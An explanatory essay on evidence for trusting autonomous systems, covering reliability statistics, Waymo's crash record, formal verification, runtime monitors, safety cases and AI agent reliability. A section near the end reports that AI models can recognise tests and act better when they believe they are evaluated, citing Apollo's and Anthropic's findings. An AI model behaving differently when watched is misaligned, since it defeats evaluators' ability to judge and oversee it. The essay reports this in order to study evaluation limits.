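Her experience provides almost no evidence about rare disasters. If the car had a flaw that caused a fatal crash once in 100,000 trips, she would still have a 99.5 percent chance of making 500 trips without one. Her trust would be the same with or without the flaw, so her trust that the car won't kill her is unwarranted.

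Airline passengers, to use Nielsen's example, are right to trust aircraft because other people's flights provide a long record and investigators study the ones that go wrong. When two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the model. A passenger could learn from this that the aircraft was unsafe without having flown on one.

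In the speech that AFCEA reported, Nielsen also compared machines to children, who gain autonomy as they get older. This is better advice, because parents usually give a child more freedom after seeing how she handles a little. An operator can do the same with a machine if each step tests what the next one requires. But a child who crosses quiet streets sensibly has learned something about traffic that will help her on busier ones, while software that works on dry motorways may fail elsewhere in ways nobody would guess. Nielsen's 2018 slides also urge engineers to keep collecting data after a system enters service, so he did not rely on familiarity alone.

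### How many successes are enough

A simple calculation shows how much failure-free testing a claim of reliability requires. If a machine fails with probability p on each trial, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants enough trials that a machine this bad would pass only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. To show with 95 percent confidence that a machine fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. The required number of trials rises to about 4.7/p if one failure occurs and 6.3/p if two occur.

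"95 percent confidence" means that a machine with a failure rate of p or higher would pass the test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that a machine that passes has a 95 percent chance of being good enough. If most of the machines a company submits are bad, many of those that pass may still be bad.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this rule to road deaths. Americans were dying at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the human rate has varied between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, which would put the requirement between about 215 and 275 million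 miles.

Measuring the fleet's actual death rate takes much more driving. An estimate accurate to within 20 percent requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles to occur if the fleet's death rate were the same as that of human drivers.

Aircraft engineers have an even harder problem, because the usual target for a system whose failure could destroy an airliner is less than one such failure in a billion flight hours. By the same rule, they would have to test the system for three billion hours, which is about 342,000 years, or 342 years with a thousand copies running at once. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in 1993 that nobody can measure the reliability of such software by testing it.

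One proposed way to reduce the testing needed to show that software is reliable is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, and failed independently, two would hardly ever fail together. But showing that they fail independently at such low rates takes as much testing as showing the reliability of the whole system directly. There is also evidence against independence. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 versions of one program, written separately by students, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independent ones would have.

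Airliners' flight software has an excellent record. Careful design can evidently produce more reliability than testing can demonstrate in advance, so engineers also need other kinds of evidence.

### What the calculation assumes

The 3/p rule treats trials as independent, but they often aren't. Driving one test loop 3,000 times provides much less evidence than completing 3,000 different trips. Cars with the same software can also all run into trouble at the same time, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco power cut.

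The system must also stay the same while the evidence accumulates. Suppose a company updates its driving software every 30 million miles. If a version completes those miles without a death, that record alone can show only that its death rate is below one per 10 million miles, which is about nine times the average American rate. Most of the code is usually unchanged, so miles driven on earlier versions should provide some evidence about the new one, but the company needs a separate argument for how much.

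A system's record is good evidence only for conditions similar to those in which it was collected. Millions of miles in Phoenix are poor evidence about driving in snow. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), a regional news story, reports that Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. The cars' long record on city streets had not established how they would perform at freeway construction sites.

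### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless cars have the longest published record of any fleet. Waymo compares them with human drivers over 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
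| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The figures include every crash in which another road user or object made contact with a Waymo car in traffic, whoever was at fault. Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

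About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be about 74 percent lower, rather than 82 percent.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by IIHS researchers, reached a similar result by a different method. The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22 percent met that standard, even counting the doubtful cases. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same areas. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

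The advantage varied between cities. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, though that figure comes from just two Waymo crashes.

Teoh and colleagues analysed the crashes independently, but they relied on Waymo for the mileage and on companies for the crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) gives a reason for caution about such descriptions. Jang had a language model sort them and compared the results with separate data on which parts of the vehicles had touched. Those data showed that the automated car had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model recognised only seven. Jang thinks the wording of the descriptions influenced the model, even though it was told to consider only the points of contact. Jang did not test human readers, who may be harder to mislead.

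Driverless cars are also often empty, so a crash can injure fewer people. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes Teoh and colleagues studied had nobody inside. Jang calculates that this explains about 42 percent of the difference in the share of crashes that injure someone, but it doesn't explain why Waymo has fewer crashes. Waymo points out that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and its reduction in crashes that inflate airbags is as large as its reduction in injuries.

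Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison, done by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, in which Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so newer cars can't account for much of Waymo's advantage.

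### Who should Waymo be compared with?

The average crash rate for human drivers includes those who are drunk, exhausted or distracted. Teoh and colleagues say that doing better than this average does not make a fleet "safe". Someone choosing between a robotaxi and driving home sober needs to know how the robotaxi compares with a sober driver, but Waymo says there aren't enough data on how far sober people drive to calculate their crash rate.

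Taxi drivers may be a better comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis. A report by Open Plans and the Sam Schwartz Transportation Program compared Waymo with New York's taxis and other hired cars. City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?*, an opinion piece that disputes the report, gives the report's figures. Waymo had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles nationally, while New York's hired cars had 2.15. But Waymo had three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone in 220 million miles, while the hired cars had 16 in 1.75 billion, so Waymo's rate of these crashes was about 50 percent higher.

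The report called Waymo's rate of serious crashes "significantly higher", but three crashes are too few to support that. If the two rates were equal, Waymo would have at least three of the 19 crashes by chance more than a third of the time. City Journal is right about this, but the numbers are also too small to show that Waymo is better than New York's taxi drivers at avoiding serious crashes, and Waymo's cars were not driving in New York's traffic.

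### The missing answer on deaths

Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their calculation assumes no deaths. City Journal counts two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 220 million miles, neither of which killed anyone in the Waymo. In one of them, in September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was struck by another car, whose driver fled.

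In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have about five fatal crashes in 220 million miles. Waymo had two. This rough comparison is encouraging, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 14 percent of the time.

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to show a difference in deaths. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has long studied the safety of driverless cars, says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that this will take a billion miles. He also notes that most of the data come from places with fairly good driving conditions.

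Waymo combines all its software versions in these figures, so they describe the fleet's past better than the version on the road today. Waymo has recently driven roughly 15 million miles a month, with about ten injury crashes expected at its usual rate. If an update doubled that rate, there would be about 20, and a careful observer would suspect a problem within a month or two. Crashes with serious injuries happen only about once every six months, so it could take years to be sure that their rate had doubled. Someone who follows these figures can therefore have warranted trust that Waymo's cars rarely injure people, but not yet that they rarely cause deaths.

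### Proving that a rule is safe

A machine has no operating record until it is in use, so engineers need other evidence beforehand. One source is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets a stated requirement. Unlike testing, which tries only some cases, a proof covers every case that its assumptions allow.

One of the projects that Farrell and colleagues describe concerned drones that inspect underground mines. GPS doesn't work there, and a drone that loses its signal has to find its own way back. Suppose its designers want it never to hit a wall, and give it this rule:

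v × t + v² / (2a) < d

Here v is the drone's speed, t is the delay before it starts to brake, a is how hard it can brake, and d is the distance to the nearest surface ahead. The left side is the distance it needs to stop. At 4 metres a second, with a delay of a quarter of a second and braking of 2 metres per second squared, the drone needs 1 + 4 = 5 metres. An engineer can prove that a drone which always obeys the rule will stop in time at any speed, including untested speeds.

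The proof holds only if its assumptions about the physical world are true. If air from the mine's ventilation halves the braking, the drone needs 9 metres to stop instead of 5. If dust makes its sensor report a wall at 8 metres that is really at 4, the drone will obey the rule and still hit the wall. Farrell and colleagues describe this kind of problem in a project on a robot arm for catching space debris. Its engineers formalised 20 requirements, some of which seemed satisfied in simulation but turned out not to be when the engineers tried real hardware.

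The requirement a system is checked against can be the weakest part of the evidence. Stopping distance is easy to state mathematically, but nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Engineers can prove that tiny changes to an image won't change how a neural network classifies it, but not that the original classification was correct. This is a large part of why Sifakis and Harel think traditional methods can't cope with autonomous systems.

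### A monitor and a simple backup

Engineers can avoid verifying the most complicated software by relying on a simpler component for safety. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex controller normally runs the system while a monitor checks whether the system is close to an unsafe state. If it is, the monitor switches control to a simple backup that engineers have verified.

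In the mine, an AI program could choose the drone's route and speed. The monitor would check the stopping rule many times a second, and the backup would only brake and hover. If the monitor switched to the backup while a drone flying at 4 metres a second still had at least 5 metres left, the drone would not hit the wall, however unpredictable the AI program was. The fighter aircraft system Auto GCAS works in much the same way, with the pilot in place of the AI program.

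This arrangement lets us prove something valuable about a machine that nobody fully understands, but only if the backup can always make the situation safe and the monitor has correct information. The dusty sensor that would cause an error in the stopping rule would cause the same error in the monitor. According to Nielsen's slides, developers often haven't verified the monitors themselves, and adding, changing or removing one means verifying the whole system again.

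Monitors can nonetheless catch real faults. In the space debris project, engineers deliberately introduced faults and the monitors detected them. This is good evidence that the monitors can detect those faults, but not that they can detect ones the engineers didn't think of.

### A small safety case

A safety case is an argument, based on such evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The following sketch of one for the mine drone takes its hazards from the project that Farrell and colleagues describe, but its evidence is invented. The overall claim is that if the drone loses its signal in this mine, it will return and land without hurting anyone.

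| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The drone notices that it has lost the signal | 3,000 simulated losses, all detected | A weak signal that comes and goes |
| It can retrace its path without GPS | 60 flights in a mock tunnel, never more than 0.4 metres off course | Longer tunnels, where errors build up |
| It won't hit a wall or a person | Proof of the stopping rule, and measured braking | Dust on the distance sensor |
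| A crash would not start a fire | Gas readings before each flight | Gas that builds up during the flight |

Writing out the argument lets critics find its weak points. By the 3/p rule, for example, the 3,000 simulated losses show a failure rate below about one in 1,000, but only for the kinds of signal loss in the simulations. The 60 flights show only that serious navigation errors happen on fewer than one flight in 20.

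The table also omits a connection between two of its rows. If the drone uses the same sensor to retrace its path and to avoid walls, dust could invalidate both claims at once. The designers of the real project examined such shared causes of failure separately, in a dependent failure analysis.

The weakest assumption in a safety case is usually that its authors have thought of every important hazard. They also normally want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case was destroyed by a fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board were killed. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the safety case's authors had assumed from the start that the aircraft was already safe. They had missed the danger that destroyed it and had left about 40 percent of the hazards on their list open.

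Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide whether new software is safe enough to release, and the crash record afterwards to check whether that process works. This division is sensible because a crash record comes too late to justify a release, and a safety case can be wrong. Outsiders can recalculate the crash record from published data, but they have to take much of the evidence in the safety case on trust.

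### Why capable AI agents can be unreliable

AI agents are much harder to verify than a drone's brakes, so most of the evidence about them comes from tests. A well-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on mostly software tasks, then estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops to a given level. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the horizon was about 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate but only about one hour at 80 percent.

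A manager who hears that an agent can do 12-hour tasks may not realise that it fails at half of them. Even on one-hour tasks, it fails one time in five. METR's method assumes that success falls along a smooth curve as tasks get longer, and on that curve the agent would reach 99 percent success only on tasks of about 11 seconds. The 11-second figure can't be taken literally, because it is far from where METR has good data and a few badly designed tasks would outweigh such rare failures. But it does show how misleading the 12-hour figure would be as a measure of reliability.

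An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent is consistent. Two agents can each complete 80 percent of a hundred tasks, one by always completing the same 80 and the other by completing any given task four times out of five. Users can learn which tasks to give the first agent and do the rest themselves. The second agent's success yesterday is a poor guide to whether it will complete the same task today, although running it again may help if somebody can recognise a correct result.

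In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 14 models on two sets of tasks and measured their consistency, robustness to small changes, predictability and severity of failures. Newer models were considerably more capable but only slightly more reliable. The tests covered a small part of what people do with agents, and developers have released stronger models since. But the finding is a good reason to measure reliability separately for each new model instead of assuming that it has kept pace with capability.

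### When a system can recognise a test

Relying on any of these results means assuming that an agent will act in use as it does in a test. That assumption failed for some Volkswagen diesel cars. In 2015 American regulators revealed that the company had programmed the cars to recognise emissions tests and to limit their pollution fully only during those tests. More tests of the same kind would not have exposed this, because the cars would have passed them.

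An AI model can do something similar without being programmed to. Models learn from enormous amounts of text, some of it about AI testing, and can often tell an artificial scenario from a real one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, warned that this had become more common and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

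Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no serious misconduct. But the model often remarked that it was probably being tested, so Apollo did not consider the results much evidence either way. Anthropic published this in its own report on the model.

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily act worse outside one. Anthropic's researchers examined this in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by suppressing the internal activity that seemed to represent being in a test. The model then misbehaved more in some scenarios. This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test, but it isn't conclusive, because interfering with a model's internal activity can have other effects.

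Developers can make tests more realistic or study what agents do in real use. Records of real use avoid the problem of realism because the agent is doing actual work, but any harm in them has already happened. That may be acceptable for ordinary mistakes, such as a broken spreadsheet formula, but studying real use is a poor way to find out whether an agent would do something catastrophic once in a million tasks.

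### Who holds the evidence

Most operators have to rely on somebody else's assessment, because a driver can't cover 275 million miles and an office worker can't run Apollo's tests. Jacovi and colleagues count this as a legitimate route to warranted trust. It works only if the assessment depends on the machine's quality. If the machine got worse, somebody would have to find out and be willing to say so, and the operator would have to hear about it.

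Certification can be weak evidence that a system is safe, as it was for the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor, and it left the software out of the pilots' manual. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Pilots trusted the new model largely because regulators had a good record with earlier ones. That was reasonable, but the approval did not depend closely enough on whether the software was safe. Regulators did respond by grounding the aircraft, but only after two crashes.

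Developers usually know the most about a machine and gain the most from a favourable verdict. An outside auditor helps if the developer can't choose the tests, block publication or easily hire someone more lenient next time. Waymo says that an independent audit found its remote assistance programme in line with good industry practice, but a passenger can't judge that finding without knowing what the auditors could examine and who chose the questions. The insurers that fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety pay for crashes, so they have good reason to want accurate figures, but the institute's researchers still had to use the mileage that Waymo chose to publish.

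Regulators can compel companies to hand over evidence, but the evidence they require may not be enough to judge a system's safety. In the United States, companies must report their driverless cars' crashes but not how far the cars drive. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that Waymo's competitors don't volunteer their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Passengers in those companies' cars therefore have to rely on the companies' own claims about how often the cars crash. Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require every company to report its mileage by month and location.
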